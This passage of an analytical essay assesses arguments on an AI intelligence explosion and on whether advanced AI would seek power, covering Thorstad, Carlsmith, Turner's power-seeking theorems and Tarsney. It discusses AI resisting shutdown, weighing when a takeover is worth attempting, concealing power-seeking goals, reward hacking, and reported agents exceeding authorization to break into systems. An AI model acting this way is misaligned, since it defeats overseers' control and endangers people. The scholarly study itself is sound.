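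Thorstad's first objection concerns the burden of proof. He argues that sustained growth of this kind would be so unusual that its advocates need excellent evidence, and that without it people should give the hypothesis low credence. The population example supports him, since most fast growth does flatten out. It is less clear how far evidence from populations and industries applies to a process in which the product does the research.

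He then argues that good ideas get harder to find. Researchers often make the easy discoveries first, just as people fishing in a pond catch the easy fish first. American regulators approved more than forty new drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s, after adjusting for inflation. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found that research productivity in semiconductors fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014. Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip every two years, held only because companies kept spending more on research. Thorstad adds that AI researchers can't avoid this problem, because easy discoveries become scarce no matter who does the research.

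Bottlenecks are another obstacle. If nine-tenths of a process can run infinitely fast and the other tenth can't speed up at all, the whole process becomes only ten times faster. Better hardware requires mines, factories and power supplies, and one slow step can delay the rest. This is a strong objection to growth of a thousandfold or more, but a weak one to a tenfold speed-up, which would still fit a decade of research into a year.

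Physical limits will also stop growth eventually. The best transistors are only about ten atoms across, and chips overheat if they draw too much power. But these limits support Thorstad's argument only if they are close. Ord (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that a hyperbola can describe growth well over many orders of magnitude before the curve levels off.

Thorstad's last reason is that intelligence grows more slowly than the computing power behind it. Neil Thompson and colleagues studied chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modeling, and found that exponential increases in computing power produced only linear gains in performance. The number of transistors in the best chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence had grown in proportion, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent, which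 Thorstad finds hard to believe.

But whether a gain counts as linear depends on the scale. Elo ratings, which Thompson's team used for chess and Go, are logarithmic, so every extra 400 points multiplies a player's odds of winning by ten. A steady rise in Elo is therefore an exponential rise in the odds. Thorstad asks his opponents for a measure of performance that grows exponentially, and says they haven't supplied one. The evaluation organization METR now has a candidate, the length of the tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long they take a skilled person. Like a chess rating, task length isn't the same thing as intelligence, but it has grown exponentially for years. Most of the forecasters in Todd's comparison expected AI to manage three-hour tasks with 80% reliability by the end of 2026, and it did so in April.

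### Chalmers and Bostrom

Chalmers defends the hypothesis with the proportionality thesis, which says that skill at designing intelligent systems always increases at least in proportion to intelligence. If that is true, each generation of AI can improve on itself by at least as much as the last one did. His evidence is that Alan Turing was only slightly better at design than an average person, yet his ability led to the computer while the average person's led to nothing important.

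Thorstad objects that one example from the start of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, can't support a claim about every later stage. He also points out that Chalmers switches between intelligence and design ability. Some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was but couldn't have designed a computer. Both objections succeed, and they leave Chalmers with very little evidence that his claim always holds.

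Bostrom offers a more detailed model, in which the rate at which intelligence grows equals optimization power (the amount of skilled effort spent on improving it) divided by recalcitrance (the effort needed for each unit of improvement). If optimization power rises in proportion to intelligence and recalcitrance stays constant, growth is exponential. If recalcitrance instead falls as intelligence rises, growth can be hyperbolic. Bostrom suggests several ways to keep recalcitrance low, such as giving an AI a larger library to learn from, running it on better hardware, or finding a single decisive insight in software. Thorstad thinks the first two are plausible but too modest to cause an explosion, and that suggesting the third only restates the hope that an explosion will happen.

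The most important argument concerns Moore's law. Bostrom supposes that AI's capacity doubles every 18 months with roughly constant effort, which would mean that recalcitrance falls as capacity grows. Thorstad replies that Bloom and colleagues showed that effort in semiconductors rose a great deal, and he concludes that recalcitrance has increased.

That conclusion doesn't follow for hardware. At one doubling every two years, the number of transistors on a chip rose about three-million-fold between 1971 and 2014. Eighteen times the effort produced yearly gains about three million times as large, so the effort per additional transistor fell by a factor of about 165,000, even though the effort per doubling rose. Bostrom defines recalcitrance per unit of intelligence, so if intelligence grew in proportion to hardware, his equation would still give faster-than-exponential growth. Thorstad's reply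 works only if each doubling of hardware raises intelligence by a fixed amount, because then the effort per unit of intelligence did rise eighteen-fold. His case against Bostrom therefore depends on the claim that performance lags behind computing power, and whether it does depends on how one measures intelligence.

### The reply from Kirk-Giannini and Davidson

The philosopher Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Tom Davidson, of the research organization Forethought, answer recent critics of the singularity hypothesis in *Rebooting the Singularity*. They distinguish a strong version of the hypothesis from a weak one that is easier to defend, and argue that the weak version is nearly as worrying for AI safety. They also defend the strong version, using evidence about progress in machine learning and a new mathematical model of when strong growth would occur.

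Bostrom and Yudkowsky argued that a sudden leap in intelligence would let one AI system dominate the world before anyone could respond. Thorstad says that without the leap, people who fear AI must explain how one system would get ahead of its rivals, how it could disempower humanity with less than godlike abilities, and why anyone should act now. A tenfold acceleration that lasted a few years would make it much easier to explain how one system would get ahead and why anyone should act now, even if AI never surpassed human intelligence by as much as humans surpass mice. It wouldn't by itself show that AI could or would disempower anyone.

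A model that Davidson and colleagues published in 2026 makes clear what an explosion requires. As Ord presents it, A stands for the efficiency of AI software, and research labor is A multiplied by the available computing power. With computing power held constant, efficiency grows at the rate

dA/dt = kA^(1+λ−β),

where k is a constant. The parameter λ measures how much extra researchers help when they work at the same time, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Growth is exponential if λ and β are equal, slower if β is larger, and hyperbolic if λ is larger. Harder ideas therefore don't rule out an explosion. They prevent one only if they get harder quickly enough to cancel the benefit of having more researchers.

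In semiconductors, eighteen times the research effort produced a three-million-fold gain. With λ set at 1, this implies a β of about 0.2 and an exponent of about 1.8. If better chips had automatically become more chip researchers, one of Thorstad's best examples of diminishing returns would have produced hyperbolic growth. This didn't happen because people did the research. As Ord notes, the model covers efficiency, not intelligence. It describes a growing workforce of AI researchers who needn't be any cleverer than before.

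Ord's own objection to the explosive version is better than any of Thorstad's five. Equations like the one above leave out the generation time, which is how long one cycle of the feedback loop takes. If training and testing a new model always takes three months, only a finite number of generations fit into any period, so capability can't become infinite by a fixed date, however large each improvement is. A true singularity requires generation times that shrink rapidly towards zero. Ord also describes growth that lies between the two types in Thorstad's comparison. If dA/dt equals A log A, for example, capability grows faster than any exponential but remains finite at every date. An explosion could therefore be very fast without being hyperbolic, which makes the strict hypothesis less likely but offers little reassurance.

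### Progress in 2026

AI now does some of the work in AI research. Ord mentions systems that help write code for new AI systems and run experiments to improve them, though he counts these as minor examples. If AI takes over more of the work, the shortage of human researchers will limit progress less. Whether ideas are getting harder to find is a separate question, because it depends on how much the research discovers, whoever does it.

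Recent progress is also some evidence that growth will not flatten soon. AI capabilities began to improve faster in 2024, and in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster trend would last. It did, and Todd explains that many of his forecasts were too low because he had aimed halfway between the old trend and the new one.

The growth in task length challenges Thorstad's claim that performance lags behind computing power more directly than it challenges his other four reasons. Diminishing returns are harder to test, because greater spending could produce faster progress even while ideas get harder to find. A few years of fast progress are also not enough to estimate how far away the physical limits are.

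None of this establishes growth over many orders of magnitude. A faster trend over a couple of years is enough to prove most forecasters wrong and make the weak version of the hypothesis more plausible. But it could be the start of hyperbolic growth, a shift to a faster exponential, or the steep part of a curve that soon flattens. To tell these apart, researchers would need to see several doublings in a row, each quicker than the last, without a matching rise in spending on chips and staff.

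## Would advanced AI seek power over humanity?

Rapid progress in AI would endanger humanity only if AI systems, or the people using them, did something catastrophic with their new abilities. Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher then at Open Philanthropy, set out the best-known argument that AI systems might do so against their developers' wishes. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, divides it into six premises about the period up to 2070. He gives each one a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones are true:

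| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
| It will be possible and affordable to build powerful AI systems that plan and act towards goals | 65% |
| There will be strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| Aligned systems will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy | 40% |
| Some misaligned systems will seek power over people in high-impact ways | 65% |
| This will scale to the full disempowerment of humanity | 40% |
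| The disempowerment will be an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product is about 5%. Carlsmith raised his estimate to more than 10% in 2022. Nate Soares, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reviewed the report and gave figures that implied 77%.

Thorstad concentrates on two of Carlsmith's premises, that alignment is difficult and that AI systems will seek power. Carlsmith supports both with instrumental convergence, the claim that certain means, such as power, are useful for so many goals that many intelligent agents will pursue them. If the probability of each premise were ten times lower, the overall probability would fall from 5% to 0.05%.

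### Wanting power and taking it

Thorstad first criticized the report in 2023, in the "Exaggerating the risks" series on his blog. He granted that more power would help almost any agent, "including humans, superhumans, toddlers, and toads", achieve its goals. It doesn't follow that the agent would try to disempower humanity, and Thorstad complained that Carlsmith had argued mainly for the usefulness of power.

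He developed the point in a working paper, *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024), and in its successor, *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026). The newer paper distinguishes three claims:

- **Goal Realization:** some means, such as power, would help to achieve a wide range of goals.
- **Goal Pursuit:** a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those means.
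- **Catastrophic Goal Pursuit:** they would be likely to pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

Nick Bostrom's influential 2012 definition of instrumental convergence moves from Goal Realization to Goal Pursuit in a single sentence. Thorstad thinks the argument for catastrophe needs Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, a much stronger claim than either. He pursues money by working for a salary, and more money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

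The example shows that the inference is invalid, but it is less reassuring about AI. Once Thorstad assumes that he would get away with the robbery, only his scruples stop him, and the two sides dispute whether AI systems will have comparable scruples. Carlsmith uses an example with no victim to illustrate that how much power people seek depends on how much they must give up to get it, as well as on their values. Few people devote their lives to founding a billion-dollar company, but most would cross the street to collect a billion-dollar check.

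Thorstad may also be asking for more than Carlsmith needs. Carlsmith's premise is that some misaligned systems will seek power, not that a wide range of intelligent agents would. If twenty systems each had an independent 5% chance of trying to take control, the chance that at least one would try is 64%. Systems with similar training wouldn't be independent, and the others might stop a single system that tried. Still, some AI systems might seek power even if most wouldn't.

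### Bad goals and good answers

The usual informal argument for Catastrophic Goal Pursuit is that developers will deploy misaligned systems, systems with goals that people don't want them to have, and that these systems would take power to achieve those goals. Thorstad agrees that some misalignment is likely. An AI that put slightly too much value on people drinking green tea would be misaligned, but that would hardly lead it to overthrow humanity. A catastrophe requires a much worse failure. The AI might give far too little weight to the harm of disempowering people, which Thorstad calls catastrophic underweighting. Or it might value some other goal so highly that achieving enough of it would outweigh that harm, which he calls rapid swamping.

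Training can produce bad goals. Sometimes developers reward the wrong thing. When researchers rewarded an agent for reducing the number of tomatoes that looked unwatered, it put a bucket over its head. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagines a superintelligent system whose goal is to cure cancer as quickly as possible, so it gives every living person tumors to test treatments. Goals can also generalize badly. Researchers trained an agent to open chests with keys, and it learned to pursue the keys themselves. In places with plenty of keys, it collected them and ignored the chests.

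Thorstad replies that such examples mostly involve very simple systems, or assume that a superintelligent system would need to be given its goals in a crude form. He put Russell's case to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that was far from the best available. When he told it to suppose it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer quickly, it listed sensible strategies. When he asked whether it would consider infecting everyone with tumors, it refused, on the grounds that its purpose was to save lives without unnecessary harm. It also rejected collecting keys and ignoring chests, because the game gave points only for opened chests. Thorstad expects bad generalization to become rarer as systems grow more capable and train on a wider range of situations.

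These answers are good evidence that GPT-4o understands what people want, and they count against any version of Russell's story in which the machine doesn't realize that people would object to the tumors. But they are weak evidence about how GPT-4o would behave, because it had no way to carry out the plan and nothing to gain from it. A model that secretly wanted power would probably refuse too, so the refusal does little to show that GPT-4o doesn't want it. Thorstad himself remarks that announcing its plans would hardly serve such a system's goals. The question about keys is even less informative. The agent in the original experiment went after keys because it had learned to pursue them, not because it had misread the rules, and an accurate summary of the scoring system wouldn't have changed that.

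### Turner's theorem

Several researchers have tried to replace the informal argument with a proof. Most of their theorems build on *Optimal policies tend to seek power* (2021), by Alexander Turner and colleagues. Their agent moves between a finite number of states, collects a reward in each one and always follows the best available plan. A discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. The power of a state s is

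Power(s) = [(1−γ)/γ] × E[V*(s) − R(s)],

where V*(s) is the total discounted reward from the best plan that starts at s, R(s) is the reward for s itself, and E is the average over the reward functions that the agent might have. Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward for the agent's present position, and the factor in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1. Power in this sense is the average ability to achieve goals from a given position.

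Turner and colleagues proved that if one position offers every future that another does, possibly with the states relabeled, the first gives the agent at least as much power as the second for "most" reward functions. Moving towards the larger set of futures also tends to be optimal, if the agent can't reach either set by some other action. They define "most" by taking a set of rewards, rearranging them among the states in every possible way, and counting how many rearrangements favor each option.

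Suppose a patient agent cares only about the state it ends up in. It can shut down, or stay on and settle in one of two other states. The three states carry rewards of 1, 2 and 3 in some order. Shutting down has the highest reward in two of the six possible orders. An agent that shuts down gets 2 on average, while one that stays on and picks the better of the other two states gets 2.67. Staying on therefore gives it more power. Turner and colleagues conjectured from results of this kind that very patient agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents.

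### The Dreamland Problem

Thorstad replaces the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states in which the agent does things like counting sheep. It can move freely around Dreamland but can never leave. In the toy case, let ten harmless states take the place of shutdown, and give the twelve states rewards from 1 to 12 in some order:

| | One shutdown state | Ten harmless states |
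|---|---|---|
| Share of rearrangements in which a harmless state is best | 1/3 | 10/12 |
| Average reward from the best harmless state | 2 out of 3 | 11.8 out of 12 |
| Average reward from the better of the two other states | 2.67 out of 3 | 8.7 out of 12 |

The reasoning that implied agents would resist shutdown now implies that most will retire to Dreamland. If Turner and colleagues accept this, developers can remove the threat by teaching their systems about Dreamland. More plausibly, a sophisticated agent would notice that the ten states are nearly the same and value them about equally. If all ten always share one reward, a harmless state is again best in only a third of the rearrangements. But the answer then depends on which differences the agent cares about, which we can't learn by counting states.

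This is a serious problem for anyone who reads the fractions as probabilities, though it doesn't show that real AI systems would accept shutdown. A defender could reply that the outside world contains differences that matter to many goals, while one round of counting sheep is much like another. That reply is reasonable, but it relies on an assumption about goals, and much of the theorem's appeal was that it needed few such assumptions.

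### What the rearrangements leave out

Thorstad also accuses Turner and colleagues of premise shifting, or arguing for a different claim from the one they need. An AI that was already trying to disempower humanity would probably resist shutdown, which helps explain why people couldn't simply switch it off, but not why it would be trying to disempower them. An agent can also gain power in Turner's sense without leaving anyone worse off. For example, an agent that wants to save the whales gains power whenever it becomes better able to save them.

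Even a preference for keeping options open might not lead to conflict. J. Dmitri Gallow's *Instrumental Convergence?* uses decision theory to study agents with randomly selected desires. According to Thorstad, Gallow's results support convergence only on preserving options, preserving current goals and leaving less to chance. Gallow also suggests that disempowering people could close off options, because it might leave fewer agents to interact with.

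Thorstad's strongest objection is that rearranged values are "motivationally inert". Suppose an agent values shutdown at 3 and the alternatives at 2 and 1. It would stay on under four of the six rearrangements of these values, but it acts on the values it has, so it shuts down. The rearrangements matter only if the agent could easily have ended up with those values. Thorstad values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Adding blackmail and murder to the list greatly increases the number of rearrangements that favor crime, but it doesn't make him any more likely to have become a criminal. Carlsmith (2024) makes a similar point in *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, using a comparison he credits to Ben Garfinkel. Most arrangements of car parts don't form a working car, but that is no reason to expect a particular car not to work.

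This defeats any argument that relies on the count alone. Thorstad goes further and says that a superintelligent agent with imperfect training would reliably conclude that shutting itself down is better than disempowering humanity. But the agent might reach that conclusion and not act on it. The same reply applies to what his working paper calls the wise fool problem, the complaint that theorists imagine AI as wise enough to overpower humanity but too foolish to respond to the reasons against doing so. A system could fully understand those reasons and still not be motivated by them.

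Turner and Prasad Tadepalli answered some of these objections in 2022 with theorems that also cover agents that aren't perfect optimizers. These include agents that choose at random among good-enough options, and many other decision procedures that a change of goals would redirect. Turner has pointed out that imitation is different, because a system that learns to copy people is biased towards what people do.

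Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár added training to the model in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023). They assumed that an agent learns one of the goals consistent with its training rewards, and proved under simplifying assumptions that it would probably avoid shutdown in a new situation. Their model is more realistic than Turner's, but it still relies on counting possible goals. An agent trained on keys and chests might value states it has never visited in many different ways, and the proof needs these to be roughly comparable in likelihood. Thorstad would reply that broad training makes some of them far more likely than others. These theorems support Goal Pursuit, at least for staying switched on, but not Catastrophic Goal Pursuit.

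### How tempting power would be

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) defends a more modest version of instrumental convergence. His agents maximize expected utility and have random goals, meaning that no outcome is more likely than another to be the one they value. An agent has more power when it can bring about a wider range of probability distributions over outcomes. If one position offers every distribution another offers and more, a random agent is more likely to choose it. If the wider range extends the narrower one in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose it and will accept at least a small risk to reach it. Survival usually widens the range, because an agent that survives can still choose to do nothing.

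Most real choices open some possibilities and close others, and Tarsney proves that no ranking of options by power can predict all such choices. Suppose there are three possible outcomes. Option A lets the agent rule out one outcome and leaves even odds on the other two. Option B lets it pick one outcome to have a 60% chance, with 20% for each of the others. An agent that values the outcomes at 1, 1 and 0 prefers A (worth 1) to B (worth 0.8). An agent that values them at 1, 0 and 0 prefers B (worth 0.6) to A (worth 0.5). Without knowing how many of the outcomes would satisfy the agent, nobody can say which option it will probably choose.

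The difficulty shrinks if an AI has a good chance of near-absolute power, meaning it could bring about almost any outcome with near-certainty. Most agents of Tarsney's kind would find that tempting, unless they already expected to do very well or would have to give up a great deal to pursue it. In a world with many powerful rivals, his theory predicts much less. His results support Goal Realization, and Goal Pursuit for agents whose goals are close to random, but he doesn't argue that real AI systems will have such goals. Catastrophic Goal Pursuit also requires showing that the AI's power would come at humanity's expense. Tarsney illustrates this gap with a group of friends ordering a pizza, who are all so deferential that any one of them could decide the toppings, which gives each of them absolute power over the pizza without reducing anyone else's.

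In his 2024 post, Carlsmith also says the temptation depends on the AI's situation, and he lists five factors: how much the AI values its best peaceful alternative, how much it values a successful takeover, how much it dislikes the steps required, how likely it is to succeed, and how bad failure would be. For example, suppose success is worth 100 to the AI and failure 0. If its peaceful alternative is worth 90, it will attempt a takeover only when the chance of success is above 90%. If it dislikes lying and violence enough to reduce the value of success to 80, it won't try even if success is certain. With the same dislike but a peaceful alternative worth only 10, it would try at any chance above 12.5%.

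Carlsmith says the classic argument avoids these trade-offs by assuming that AI could take over very easily and in many different ways. When a reader quoted Thorstad's criticism in the comments on the post, Carlsmith called instrumental convergence "one of the weakest parts" of his 2021 report. He still thinks it reasonable to expect a misaligned system to seek power in some circumstances, but whether it would do so in the circumstances it faces depends on how well people control its goals, abilities and options. For AI that couldn't take over easily, he sees no very clean argument, only a list of challenges that become more worrying as takeover gets easier. Carlsmith therefore concedes much of Thorstad's complaint about the argument, but not that the risk is negligible.

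Other commenters disagreed about the peaceful alternative. Matthew Barnett argued that an AI could get rich by working and trading within the law, without the losses and dangers of a war. One critic expected misaligned AI to value almost nothing that people could offer it. Another objected that an AI might also gain control legally, through persuasion or lobbying, with equally disastrous results.

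### Testing motives and behavior

A more direct test than Thorstad's questions to GPT-4o would separate what a model understands from what it pursues. Researchers could teach a model that its grader wants one thing and its users want another, then observe whose wishes it follows.

If the model sided with the grader, ignorance couldn't explain it, because the model would know what each side wanted. This result would weaken Thorstad's inference from good understanding to good motives, but it would be little evidence about whether the model would seek power. Control over the grading process would help a model that wants high grades, which is an instance of Goal Realization. To test Goal Pursuit, researchers would also have to give the model a chance to take that control and see whether it tried.

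An experiment could also support Thorstad's view. If training a model to give good ethical advice made it behave better in quite different situations, good values would seem to generalize, as his objection to counting rearrangements suggests. That would count against Catastrophic Goal Pursuit as the normal result of training, though a laboratory test is very different from a real opportunity to take power. The test would also have to differ a good deal from the training, or the good behavior might only reflect training on similar cases.

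OpenAI and Anthropic have disclosed cases outside such tests in which AI agents exceeded their authorization and broke into other systems. These cases give some support to Goal Pursuit, but none was an attempt to disempower humanity. The absence of such attempts is weak evidence for Thorstad's view, because on Carlsmith's account even an AI that wanted control would have little reason to try while it expected to fail.
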